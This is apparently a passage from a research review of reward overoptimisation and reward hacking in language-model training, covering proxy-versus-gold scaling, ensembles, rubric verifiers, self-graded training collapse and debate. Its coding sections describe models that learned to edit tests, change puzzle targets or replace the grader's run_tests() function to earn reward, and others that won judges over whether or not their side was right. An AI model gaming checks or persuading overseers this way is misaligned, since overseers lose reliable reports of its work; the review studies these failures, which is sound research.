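| Gold score at twice the peak's d | 0 | 0.54 |
| d at which the whole gain is gone | 4 | 20.1 |

In this example, the true score under best-of-n peaks when the proxy is used to choose among about 147 answers. The reinforcement learning curve falls more gently after its peak because ln d grows slowly.

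The second formula is easy to misquote without its logarithm, which turns it into the best-of-n formula. With the reinforcement learning coefficients, that mistake would put the peak at d = 1.5, a KL divergence of only 2.25. Stopping there would achieve about half of the available gain.

### What moved the peak

With larger proxies, the true score peaked higher and later. In the reinforcement learning runs, α was nearly the same for every proxy size, while β fell smoothly as the proxies grew. The peak is very sensitive to β. In the invented example, cutting β from 0.12 to 0.09 moves the peak from d = 7.39 to d = 20.1 and raises the true score there from 0.89 to 1.81. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart, and read the fall in β as a sign that larger proxies handle unfamiliar answers better.

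In a comparison of only two language model sizes, the larger model didn't overoptimise any sooner. The model with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation than the one with 1.2 billion, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

More training data for the proxy also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons did not improve the gold score, whereas training on 8,000 different comparisons gave a much higher one. Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of adding data.

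*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proposes a theory of how the peak gold score depends on the number of comparisons, M. Its experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score grew roughly in proportion to √(ln M). The theory explains this by noting that M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, so at most they can identify the best of those answers. If answer quality is normally distributed, the best of m answers exceeds the average by roughly √(2 ln m) standard deviations. By that rule, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 would raise the peak by only about 40%. The theory also implies that the KL divergence a developer allows should grow with ln M.

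For the smallest proxy, a curve based on ln M fitted almost exactly as well as one based on √(ln M), so the data show strongly diminishing returns but don't determine the exact formula. The experiments selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model, so they don't test whether the rule holds for reinforcement learning.

In Gao and colleagues' runs, the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point, whatever the size of the KL penalty, so the penalty worked like early stopping. At a given distance, the penalty raised only the proxy score, which widened the gap between the two scores. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings.

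Their formula also suggests that replacing the proxy partway through would help. Suppose a developer divides a run of length d into k equal stages and trains a fresh reward model on new data for each. If α and β stay the same and the stages' distances add up to d, each stage contributes (d/k)(α − β ln(d/k)), and the total exceeds that of a single stage by βd ln k. In the invented example, dividing the run up to d = 7.39 into four stages would add 1.23 to the gold score. Gao and colleagues derived this gain but didn't test it, and it can't keep growing indefinitely as k increases.

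### Combining several reward models

If some of a proxy's errors arise by chance during training, other proxies trained on the same data may not share them. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested this with ensembles of five reward models that differed only in their random seeds. The gold model had 7 billion parameters and the language model had 1.4 billion. In some runs they reversed 25% of the gold model's labels, to match roughly how often human annotators disagree with each other.

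They compared three ways of combining the scores. Suppose four reward models give an answer 1.0 and the fifth gives it 3.0. Taking the mean gives a reward of 1.4, so a single faulty model can still raise the reward. Worst-case scoring takes the minimum, 1.0. Uncertainty-weighted scoring subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean. The variance here is 0.64, so with a multiplier of 0.5 the reward is 1.08.

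For best-of-n with up to 12,500 answers, worst-case and uncertainty-weighted scoring showed no overoptimisation, even with the reversed labels. Taking the mean still led to overoptimisation when labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, worst-case and uncertainty-weighted scoring reduced overoptimisation, but needed a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01, to eliminate it. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which greatly reduced performance. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reproduced the rise and fall of the gold score in another family of models, and reduced overoptimisation with an ensemble that needs fewer computing resources, one reward model with three output layers.

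Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion. In their experiments, ensembles beat single reward models, and worked better when members differed in pretraining, not just fine-tuning. But some reward hacking remained even then, because every member made similar errors. The five models in each of Coste and colleagues' ensembles started from the same pretrained model, so they probably shared errors too. Coste and colleagues' plots would reveal a shared error only if the gold model didn't also make it.

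### A weak verifier and a stronger panel

Many open-ended tasks have no answer key, so developers can have a language model grade each response against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria written for that prompt. The criteria for a medical prompt might be that the response lists at least three symptoms and that it recommends seeing a doctor. The reward is the share of the total weight that the response earns.

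In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained an open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in this way on medical and science questions. They trained it twice in each domain, changing only the verifier. The reference score used the unanimous judgements of a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. On the untrained model's responses, the weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. The strong verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92.1% in both domains.

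With the weak verifier, the training reward rose sharply and peaked at or near the end of each run. The panel's score rose much less and levelled off. The table also gives scores on HealthBench, a separate medical test in which another model, GPT-4.1, graded answers using rubrics written by physicians.

| Training step | Panel score, medical, weak verifier | Panel score, science, weak verifier | HealthBench, weak verifier | HealthBench, strong verifier |
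|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.246 | 0.302 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 100 | 0.332 | 0.330 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
| 200 | 0.365 | 0.353 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 250 | 0.379 | 0.357 | 0.291 | 0.307 |
| 350 | 0.379 | 0.355 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.360 | 0.353 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and then lost about 19% of its gain. (The paper's text says 25%, but its own scores give 19%.) The model trained with the strong verifier kept improving until about step 350. Since both runs had the same starting model and settings, the plateau under the weak verifier wasn't the limit of what the model could learn. But Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so the small declines could partly reflect chance differences between runs.

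To see what the model was learning, they looked at criteria that the verifier had newly credited since the previous checkpoint, 25 steps earlier. They measured the share of this new credit, by weight, that all three panel members rejected because they couldn't find what the criteria described in the responses. Under the weak verifier, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Larger versions of the model, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, also started near 39% in medicine and rose by about 25 points. Under the strong verifier, the share stayed between 15% and 28% with no upward trend.

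The verifiers erred by giving full credit when a response met only part of a criterion, inferring a claim that the response never made, or accepting a statement that was on the right topic but didn't make the specific point required. The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions.

Running three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a measure that needs no outside judge, the self-internalization gap. They give the model the rubric, sample ten responses per prompt, and calculate the probability the model assigns to those responses with and without the rubric. The gap is the average log-probability per token without the rubric minus the average with it. If the averages are −1.3 and −0.8, the gap is −0.5. A gap closer to zero means the model already tends to write as if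 it had been given the rubric.

Within each run, the gap's correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. In the medical runs with the weak verifier, stopping where the gap peaked would have lost at most 0.13% of the best panel score across all three model sizes. Stopping where the training reward peaked would have lost between 0.45% and 1.81%, so the practical benefit of using the gap was small.

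The self-internalization gap also can't detect a bad rubric, because it treats responses written to satisfy the rubric as the ideal. Mahmoud and colleagues tested the rubrics separately by comparing the trained model with its starting model on medical questions. They used the strong verifier's run to limit the effect of grading errors. The same three panel models judged the responses with and without the rubric. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they didn't. The gap had kept closing until the end of this training run.

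The ratings that judges gave without the rubric suggest why. On a scale of 1 to 7, completeness rose from 4.56 to 5.63, but factual correctness fell from 4.85 to 4.00 and conciseness from 5.71 to 2.80. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. The average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Longer responses contained more claims and therefore more false ones, although the share of claims that were false was almost uncorrelated with how well a response met the criteria that rewarded including something. These are correlations, and nobody retrained the model on rebalanced rubrics to test the explanation.

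### Adding one known bias

Two verifiers differ in many ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of a single flaw. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately added a flaw to the reward. They used a model judge's score as the clean reward and added 0.5 whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature, such as self-praise or particular words. They then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on the combined score, using either an instruction-following or a healthcare dataset.

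Reward hacking appeared in six of the eight combinations of dataset and bias. It began between step 68 and step 478, after which the clean score levelled off or fell while the combined score kept rising. Wang and colleagues suspect that in the other two combinations, the model produced the rewarded feature too rarely for the bonus to reinforce it. Hacking tended to start earlier when the feature often accompanied good responses early in training. Rewarding good responses would then have made the feature more common even without the bonus.

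Training without the bonus raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. With a bonus for self-praise, the score fell to 36.1. With bonuses for particular words or for blessing phrases, it ended at 44.4 and 43.2, respectively, still slightly above the starting score. Reward hacking made the model worse in the self-praise run, and in the other two it prevented most of the improvement seen without a bonus. Comparing only the scores before and after those two runs would not have revealed the lost improvement.

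### Coding tasks with a loophole

In some tasks, the true score can be computed exactly. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses a puzzle in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model receives the puzzle in one file and the test in another, and it can edit both. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes. The true reward is 1 only if the expression solves the original puzzle, which simple arithmetic can check. A model can therefore cheat to earn the proxy reward by changing the target or making the test always pass.

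When Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models directly on the proxy, only two learned to cheat. The other six got better at the puzzle, even though the loophole was open throughout. This may be because their samples contained too little cheating for training to reinforce.

Giving the models examples of cheating changed this. Khalifa and colleagues first fine-tuned models on 15,599 solutions from a stronger model, o4-mini. They kept every solution that passed the test, including the roughly 1.2% (fewer than 200) that passed by cheating. The models almost never cheated at the start of reinforcement learning, but several soon learned to. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ended up cheating on 96.3% of problems, while Llama 3.1 8B hardly cheated at all. In some models the true reward had levelled off before cheating became widespread. Others stopped producing correct solutions they had previously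 found, so the same loophole could lead to a plateau or a decline.

*Right in the Right Way* (2026) reuses this environment with demonstrations, 10% of which cheat. It also includes a comparison model trained directly on the true reward. Models trained only on the proxy quickly learned to exploit it. In some examples, they abandoned the arithmetic and edited the test.

In a similar experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-4B for 200 steps on programming problems with and without a loophole. The loophole let the model replace run_tests(), a function the grader called, with its own version. Before training, the model cheated or tried to cheat in 0.09% of its answers. When trained with the loophole, it learned to replace the function after about 80 to 100 steps. By the end, about 79% of its answers to the evaluation problems passed only its own tests, and another 14% were correct but replaced the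 function anyway. The model trained without the loophole almost never cheated, so the loophole, not reinforcement learning in general, caused the cheating.

In some of these runs, the answers in which the model replaced the test later included fewer correct solutions and more wrong ones. This is expected, because once the model's own test always passes, a correct solution earns no more reward than a wrong one, and the reward does nothing to preserve the model's ability to solve the problem.

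### What a gold score can establish

Arithmetic shows whether a model has solved a number puzzle, but most of the other gold scores here are outputs of models. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gap between the curves shows how badly the proxy imitates the gold model, but it doesn't directly show what people would think of the answers. If both models overrate confident writing, for example, training could raise both scores while the answers got worse. A fall in the gold score could also be misleading, because heavily optimised answers may be unlike anything in the gold model's training data. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want, and that errors shared between reward models might limit how well the design transfers to real use.

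There is therefore good evidence that optimising a learned proxy can make its scores stop matching those of the scorer it was trained to imitate. It is much less certain that this would happen at the same KL divergence if the true score came from human judgement.

Mahmoud and colleagues compared their panel and both verifiers with medical and science experts on about 3,200 judgements in each domain. They measured agreement with macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to passes and fails. The panel's members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, the strong verifier about 80, and the weak verifier 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. The experts' labels support treating one verifier as stronger than the other, but they give little reason to trust the panel over the strong verifier, so when those two disagree about a newly credited criterion, either could be wrong.

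Requiring unanimity didn't help much. The panel's unanimous judgements scored 80.5 and 80.3, no better than its best single member, which suggests that the three models often make the same mistakes. Experts also disagree among themselves, so even a perfect judge would score below 100. The responses came from GPT-4 models, so this comparison doesn't show how accurate the panel is on text optimised to score well with a verifier.

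The judges' preference for the starting model when they worked without a rubric also depends on their instructions. They had to count false claims and rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate response. This standard is sensible for medical advice, but it counts against the long responses that training produced. Judges with different instructions might have preferred the starting model less often.

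Using two judges can expose some of these problems. In *When RLHF Fails*, Abahana (2026) trained small models, about the size of GPT-2, and had two language models rate their responses for helpfulness. In the most aggressively optimised runs, the two judges' scores moved in opposite directions in 9.38% of comparisons between successive checkpoints on the same prompt. In 14.45%, the reward rose while the main judge's score fell. In 3 of the 12 training settings, such cases did not show up in the checkpoint averages.

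However, random variation could explain much of this. In those aggressive runs, the reward and the main judge's score both rose 26 times and both fell 27 times. The reward rose while the judge's score fell 37 times, and the opposite happened 30 times. Two unrelated scores fluctuating at random would give a similar split.

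## Experiments in which a model grades itself

When a model's own answers supply the reward, researchers can check whether training works without a gold model. They can train on problems with known answers and use those answers only to measure accuracy. Several groups have done this with maths, science and programming problems, mostly with models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Accuracy usually rose at first, then levelled off in some runs and collapsed in others.

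### One round of training

Shafayat and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which its developers had already trained heavily on maths. In each round, the model writes 32 responses to each of 16 problems, and a program extracts the final answers. The most common answer to each problem becomes its label, and responses that match the label earn the reward. Responses without a readable answer don't count towards the label, and a problem with no readable answers drops out of the round. Each round ends with one update to the model, which includes a small penalty for moving away from the starting model.

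The next round uses the updated model, so the labels can change as the model does. The program also compares only final answers, so a response can earn the full reward whatever reasoning comes before its answer.

### Early gains and later collapse

Shafayat and colleagues trained the model separately on three sets of problems: 12,000 from a standard collection called MATH, 919 from past papers of the American AIME competition, and the 17,398 harder problems of a set called DAPO. They then tested it on three other sets of competition problems. For each training set, peak accuracy was about double the starting model's. With MATH and AIME, the peak matched the best result from training on correct answers, within statistical error.

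With DAPO, accuracy at first rose as fast as in the run with correct answers. It peaked after about 400 to 600 rounds, at 75% of that run's final accuracy, and then fell, while the run with correct answers kept improving slowly. A full pass through DAPO takes about 1,087 rounds, so the model had seen at most 55% of the problems when its accuracy peaked, and memorising repeated problems can't explain the fall. On MATH, accuracy collapsed only after more than two passes, or 1,500 rounds.

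As accuracy on DAPO fell, the reward and the KL divergence jumped, and the model ended up writing stray text before a constant answer. But a collapsed model can still write correct reasoning. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* trained a general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-3B, on science problems with a majority-vote reward. The model improved for a while, then collapsed after about 500 updates. At update 846, it correctly calculated that a sugar solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, and in another problem it derived the right formula for the maximum speed of a wheel. It then gave 0 as its final answer to both. Both responses earned the full reward because all the other sampled responses had ended in 0 too.

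*Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) includes a similar response from a model trained by majority vote. The model adds 109 and 33 to get 142, then states that the value is 0. These three hand-picked responses show that a model can still solve a problem when its measured accuracy suggests that it can't, but they don't show how common this is.

### Five rewards and three kinds of failure

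He and colleagues tested whether other rewards that need no correct answers fail in the same way. They trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on DAPO with five such rewards and tuned the settings separately for each.

| Reward | What earns a high score | How accuracy was lost |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | A final answer that matches the most common one | Gradual decline |
| Self-certainty | Next-token probabilities that are far from uniform | Gradual decline |
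| Probability | A high probability for the response as a whole | Responses became too short |
| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log-probability for the tokens written | Responses became repetitive |
| Token-level entropy | Little uncertainty about each next token, on average | Responses became repetitive |

The formulas explain the last three failures. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a response of 10 tokens has a probability of 0.35, and one of 100 tokens has a probability of about 0.00003. A model rewarded for probable responses can therefore raise its reward by stopping early. The two entropy rewards are averaged over the tokens, so the model gains nothing by stopping early, but it can raise its reward by padding a response with predictable text. Repeating a phrase is an easy way to do this.

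Majority voting and self-certainty had not collapsed after one pass through the data. He and colleagues then varied the randomness of sampling, the batch size, the KL penalty and the number of responses per problem to find settings that would keep training stable. They combined the most stable choices in a longer run, but accuracy still collapsed at around 1,000 updates, or roughly four passes.

They conclude that these choices affect when a model collapses, not whether it does. That is a strong claim to base mainly on one small model and one problem set, and their results with small training sets are an exception.

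### Gains that don't depend on correct labels

He and colleagues trained the model on 25 maths problems, one at a time, for 100 updates each, to see what self-graded training changes. They used the trajectory-level entropy reward, so the results are only indirect evidence about majority voting. After each run, they checked which answer the model gives when it always picks the most probable next token.

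That answer went from wrong to right on two of the 25 problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model became more confident in an answer that was already right or already wrong, as the sharpening theorem suggests. Some of the three changes may be noise, since per-problem results can shift without any training.

The effects on other problems were harder to explain. He and colleagues trained the model on six problems, again one at a time, for which the highest-scoring response was usually wrong. The model then learned to solve two other problems it had previously got wrong. In another experiment, they trained with majority voting on 32 problems chosen because the model's most common answer was wrong. After 100 updates, none of the labels was correct, yet accuracy rose on two competition tests.

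If a model improves even when its labels are wrong, some of the improvement must come from something other than learning which answers are correct. He and colleagues mention earlier research that attributes the early gains to learning the right output format. The results in *Co-rewarding* also suggest this. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 71% on a set of competition problems but only 26% on much easier school problems, probably because of how it presented its answers more than its ability at maths. Training on correct answers would also fix such faults, so the early match between the two kinds of training is weaker evidence than it seems that agreement is a good substitute for correctness.

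### Small training sets level off

He et al. found that training set size can determine whether a model collapses. They trained with majority voting for 600 updates on random subsets of DAPO containing 32 to 16,384 problems. Accuracy did not collapse with 32 or 128 problems, but it did with 512 or more. When they repeated the smaller runs with three random seeds, the model never collapsed with 32 problems and always collapsed with 512.

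With 32 problems, the KL divergence reached only 0.057, about half its value with 512. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that on a small set, the model's answers to each problem soon all agree, and the reward then stops changing the model. In their account, a large set still contains problems on which the answers differ, so the model can gain more reward from a habit that produces agreement on all of them, such as always answering 0. Neither group tested this explanation directly.

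The plateau in *From the Inside Out* fits this pattern. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B by majority vote on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME and tested it on the same problems. This is test-time training, in which a model adapts to a test without seeing the answers. The model's accuracy rose from 7.5% to 22.1% and levelled off without collapsing. Accuracy levelled off in the same way when Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on this test.

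Qwen2.5-7B reached 62.7% when rewarded for correct answers, but it trained on the test's own answer key and could have memorised it. The figure is therefore not a fair estimate of how far majority voting fell short.

### How long a model lasts

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* compares models from the Qwen and Llama families, trained on 1,024 problems. With majority voting, only the maths-specialised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B showed a lasting improvement, on both maths and science. Self-certainty led to collapse in every case, including the specialised model, which collapsed on maths after about 200 updates.

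He and colleagues turned these differences into a measure called the Model Collapse Step. They train a model by majority vote and track its reward accuracy, the share of responses that get the same reward from the vote as they would from the correct answer. When every response gives the same wrong answer, the vote rewards all of them when none should be rewarded, so reward accuracy is zero. The Model Collapse Step is the first update at which reward accuracy drops below 1%.

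He et al. measured how many updates of self-graded training seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families could undergo before collapsing, with settings chosen to bring on collapse quickly. The models lasted between 14 and 195 updates. Those that lasted longer also tended to gain more accuracy when trained separately on correct answers. A developer could therefore use a short self-graded run to choose a model for full training. Testing all seven models this way took about 1.2 billion tokens, compared with 6.7 billion for the full runs.

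The correlation is based on only seven models. Three collapsed within 22 updates and the other four lasted at least 112, so it may mostly reflect a difference between weak and strong models. He and colleagues also present the measure as having the advantage of needing no correct answers, but calculating reward accuracy as they define it requires them, even though the training does not.

### When the model also writes the problems

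In some training loops, the model writes its own problems and grades its own answers. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) warns that the parts of such a loop can adapt to one another while performance on independent criteria stops improving or declines.

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) studied a loop of this kind in which one model, Qwen3-4B-Base, plays two roles. As the proposer, it writes a short Python program and an input. As the solver, it predicts what the program will print. The proposer gets a higher reward when the solver fails more often. A filter called the data gate decides which tasks enter the training pool. A strict gate admits a program only if it runs and gives the same output twice. With the gate off, any task in a readable format enters the pool.

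Each of the solver's 16 answers receives a self-consistency reward equal to the share of the 16 that agree with it, counting itself. This differs slightly from a majority vote. To detect decoupling, Pu and colleagues subtract the solver's true accuracy from its average reward and call the result the intrinsic-grounded gap.

Suppose 12 of the 16 answers give the same wrong output and the other 4 are right. The wrong answers score 0.75 each and the right ones score 0.25 each, for an average of 0.625. Accuracy is 0.25, so the gap is 0.375. If all 16 answers agree, the gap is 0 when they are right and 1 when they are wrong.

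Pu and colleagues ran seven combinations of rewards and gate settings, and repeated them in a simple artificial language with 15 operators, in which every valid program outputs exactly one whole number. In the table, "true" rewards depend on the program's actual output. For the solver, "own" means agreement among answers, and for the proposer it means the output that the model itself gave for the program.

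| Proposer's reward | Solver's reward | Gate | Accuracy, Python | Accuracy, simple language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | – | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| True | True | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| True | Own | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Own | Own | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| True | True | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Own | True | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| True | Own | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Own | Own | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

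In Python, the gate determined the outcome. Without it, the gap for solvers with a self-consistency reward reached about 1 within roughly 200 steps. Solvers with a true reward also failed, but because the pool filled with programs whose output can vary from run to run. For example, the output may depend on the order in which Python stores a set. A "correct" output for such a program is arbitrary, so the solver learned nothing useful from the reward.

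Pu and colleagues conclude that no reward they tested is sufficient without the gate. That holds for Python. In the simple language, however, a true reward prevented collapse without any gate, though accuracy stayed close to its starting level.

They also report that in Python, with the gate off and a self-consistency reward for the solver, collapse came sooner when the proposer had a true reward, though they compared only two runs. They suggest that such a proposer writes cleaner tasks, on which the solver's answers agree more easily. In the simple language, however, final accuracy was higher when the proposer had a true reward, 0.38 against 0.18.

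### A leaky gate

Pu and colleagues then let each invalid task through the gate with a fixed probability. They used self-consistency for the solver and the proposer's own claimed outputs for the proposer. With a strict gate, the training gap was 0.16 and accuracy on new tasks of the same kind was 0.674. When 5% of invalid tasks got through, the gap rose to 0.44 but accuracy barely changed, at 0.668. Accuracy was 0.651 when 20% got through and 0.004 when 40% did.

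A broader average over several kinds of task did not show this failure with the 40% leak. It was 0.329, slightly above its starting value of 0.313, and fell below that only when the leak reached 70%.

Each leak rate was a separate run, so these results show that the gap responds to less contamination than accuracy does, but not how much warning a developer would get within one run. The share of the pool that is invalid also depends on how many of the proposed programs are invalid. With a 5% leak, about 5% of the admitted programs would be invalid if half of the proposed ones were, and almost half would be if 95% of the proposed ones were.

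A 5% leak may not be as harmless as it seemed. In another run, Pu and colleagues kept the gate strict for 150 steps and then introduced the same leak. By step 450, accuracy was 0.42, compared with 0.67 under a strict gate. Oddly, the later leak did a lot of damage even though one present from the beginning did almost none. Chance differences between runs may partly explain this.

Even a strict gate did not keep accuracy rising. With true rewards for both roles, the model learned quickly for about 160 steps, more slowly until about 440, and then stopped improving. With a strict gate, fewer than 1% of the proposer's tasks entered the pool late in training, so the model was running out of new problems. Loosening the gate did not help.

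### Methods meant to prevent collapse

The simplest remedy is to stop training when accuracy peaks, which keeps the best checkpoint but can't improve on it. Shafayat and colleagues found that accuracy peaked at about the same round on all their test sets, so a developer could use any of them to decide when to stop. Correct answers for 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems, were enough for this.

Shafayat and colleagues also trained on only the easiest third of DAPO. One way they identified these problems was by how often the model's answers agreed with each other, which doesn't require knowing the correct answers. Three passes through this third take about as many rounds as one pass through the full set, but accuracy did not collapse. It reached a level comparable to training on all of DAPO with correct answers. They describe this as delaying reward hacking, since they didn't show that it would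 never happen.

A third option is to fix the labels before training. Shafayat and colleagues collected majority votes from the starting model and used them as labels throughout training. Training was much more stable than with constantly updated votes, and accuracy was comparable.

Zhang and colleagues developed two variations on this idea. In the first, another model rephrases every problem. The majority answer to the rephrased problem becomes the label for the original, and vice versa. In the second, the labels come from a "teacher", a slowly changing copy of the model. After each update, the teacher's parameters become a weighted average of their old values and the current model's, with at least 99% of the weight on the old values. A sudden shift in the model's answers therefore takes time to affect the labels. The table gives results for Qwen3-4B-Base after training on about 14,100 DAPO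 problems.

| Source of the labels | School maths (GSM8K) | MATH500 | AMC | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.2% | 71.2% | 21.1% | 4.6% |
| The model's current votes | 64.1% | 73.4% | 40.8% | 9.2% |
| Votes on rephrased problems | 75.9% | 73.8% | 43.8% | 10.6% |
| Slowly changing teacher | 91.9% | 77.8% | 48.5% | 14.3% |
| Both methods together | 90.5% | 79.2% | 49.0% | 15.1% |
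| Correct answers | 85.1% | 83.6% | 52.9% | 20.6% |

The teacher clearly helped, though correct answers still gave better results on the three harder tests. Rephrasing was less reliable, and kept training stable on MATH but let accuracy collapse on DAPO. When Zhang and colleagues trained the same model on MATH, the teacher had little advantage over ordinary voting, scoring 78.0% against 77.4% on MATH500 and slightly lower on school maths.

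The teacher's stability has also been shown only over a limited time. The plotted runs last about 300 updates of 128 problems each, or fewer than three passes through DAPO. The most stable run by He and colleagues went on for longer than that before it collapsed.

*From the Inside Out* instead shrinks the updates for a problem when the model gives very few different answers to it. Combined with votes weighted by the model's confidence, this penalty raised average scores by 0.5 to 4.3 points over ordinary voting across five models. The penalty itself contributed less than one point for each model. On the AIME run that had levelled off, the full method greatly reduced agreement, which was the proxy, but accuracy rose only from 22.1% to 23.5%, less than half a problem out of 30.

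He and colleagues had more success when the model checked its answers instead of voting on them. They used the puzzle of combining given numbers to reach a target. The checks became less accurate at around step 200, as training began to exploit them, then recovered to above 50% accuracy, while the true score kept rising. An instruction-trained model went from just over 60% correct to more than 80%. The base version of the same model succeeded with only one of the two checking prompts. The puzzle suits this method because checking a proposed solution is much easier than finding one, which is not true of most competition maths.

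### Competing explanations for collapse

He and colleagues attribute collapse mainly to the starting model, especially whether its confident answers tend to be right. Their seven models lasted very different lengths of time with the same reward and problems. But the models also differed in size and design, so an experiment that changes a single model is better evidence.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* includes an experiment in which a model grades itself by majority voting. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct made no progress with this method. The researchers further trained the base version of this model on 52 billion tokens of maths text, then fine-tuned it on worked reasoning for 43,500 problems. After this preparation, majority voting produced substantial gains. Fine-tuning on the same problems without the reasoning did not have this effect. However, the study's standard runs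 last 496 updates, so the extra preparation may have delayed a collapse instead of preventing it.

Shafayat and colleagues blame the reward, because it is given for agreement whether or not the answer is right. Their best evidence is that the same model, on the same problems, kept improving when trained on correct answers and stayed stable when trained on fixed votes. The fixed votes included all the starting model's mistakes, so wrong labels alone did not cause the collapse in this experiment. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* supports this with results from Qwen models, which still improved at maths and science when the researchers replaced up to 70% of the correct labels with the model's own most common wrong answer.

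Pu and colleagues attribute collapse mainly to the data. With the same model and rewards, turning on the gate raised final accuracy in Python from 0.007 to 0.67. But models trained by majority vote also collapsed on the DAPO problems, which have definite answers and so should pass a gate that only removes ambiguous tasks. A strict gate may be enough to prevent collapse when the model writes its own tasks, but valid problems are not enough in general. Pu and colleagues describe their account as complementary to the one based on the starting model. In their view, the starting model influences which answer the model collapses to, and the gate determines whether it collapses.

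Some of the evidence fits more than one explanation. For example, training on the easiest third of DAPO changes the data, but it also selects problems on which the starting model's votes are more likely to be right.

An experiment could separate the three factors by varying all of them. It could use Llama-3.2-3B with and without the extra maths and reasoning training. Each version would train separately with current votes, fixed votes and correct answers, both on a large set of valid problems and on an equally large set that included ambiguous ones. Each of the 12 combinations would need several random seeds and well over 1,000 updates.

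If the starting model determines whether training collapses, the unprepared version should collapse even with fixed votes, and the prepared version should survive even with current votes. If collapse happens because the model keeps updating its own labels, both versions should collapse with current votes and survive with fixed ones. If the data determine the result, both versions should survive on valid problems with any of the three kinds of label. The DAPO results already make that last outcome unlikely.

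To learn why the starting model matters, the researchers could choose problems on which both versions begin with the same share of correct majority answers. If both then collapsed at about the same time, the accuracy of those first votes would explain why the prepared version had lasted longer before. If the prepared version still lasted longer, something else about its training must be protecting it.

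## Experiments in which a judge's approval is the success score

A model scored by a separate judge can raise its reward by becoming more persuasive, even if its answers don't improve, just as a model that scores itself can raise its reward by agreeing with itself. In the experiments below, the proxy is how often a judge sides with the model, and the target metric is the accuracy of either the judge's verdicts or the model's answers.

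### Debate and consultancy

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) compares two ways of training a model to persuade a judge. Each question was about a short story and had one right and one wrong answer. The model could read the story, but the judge saw only the passages the model quoted from it. In debate, two copies of the model argued for opposite answers. Each gave an opening speech without seeing the other's, then a second speech after reading both. In consultancy, a single model gave two speeches for an answer the researchers assigned, which was the right one half the time.

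The debaters and consultants were versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which the researchers fine-tuned on human verdicts from earlier debates and consultancies, partly because the original version sided with consultants 72% of the time. In training, the Llama model wrote two versions of a speech, and the update favoured the one that left the judge more confident in the model's side, whether or not that side was correct.

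Debate and consultancy training both made the models more persuasive. Debate training raised the debater's win rate against other checkpoints from 31% to 67%, and judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points on 433 test questions. Consultancy training raised the consultant's share of votes from 36% to 50% (52% in the paper's discussion), but judge accuracy showed no clear change.

The judge's mistakes changed even though its accuracy stayed flat. Across checkpoints, it was right in 68% of consultancies on average. If accuracy was 68% both before and after training, the vote shares imply that the judge went from accepting 54% of right answers to 68%, and from 18% of wrong answers to 32%, so the extra correct verdicts and extra mistakes cancelled out. The higher vote share doesn't prove that the consultant exploited the judge, since a perfect judge would also side with the consultant half the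 time. Arnesen and colleagues suspect that the judge was too sceptical at first because it had learned from speeches by people and a stronger model.

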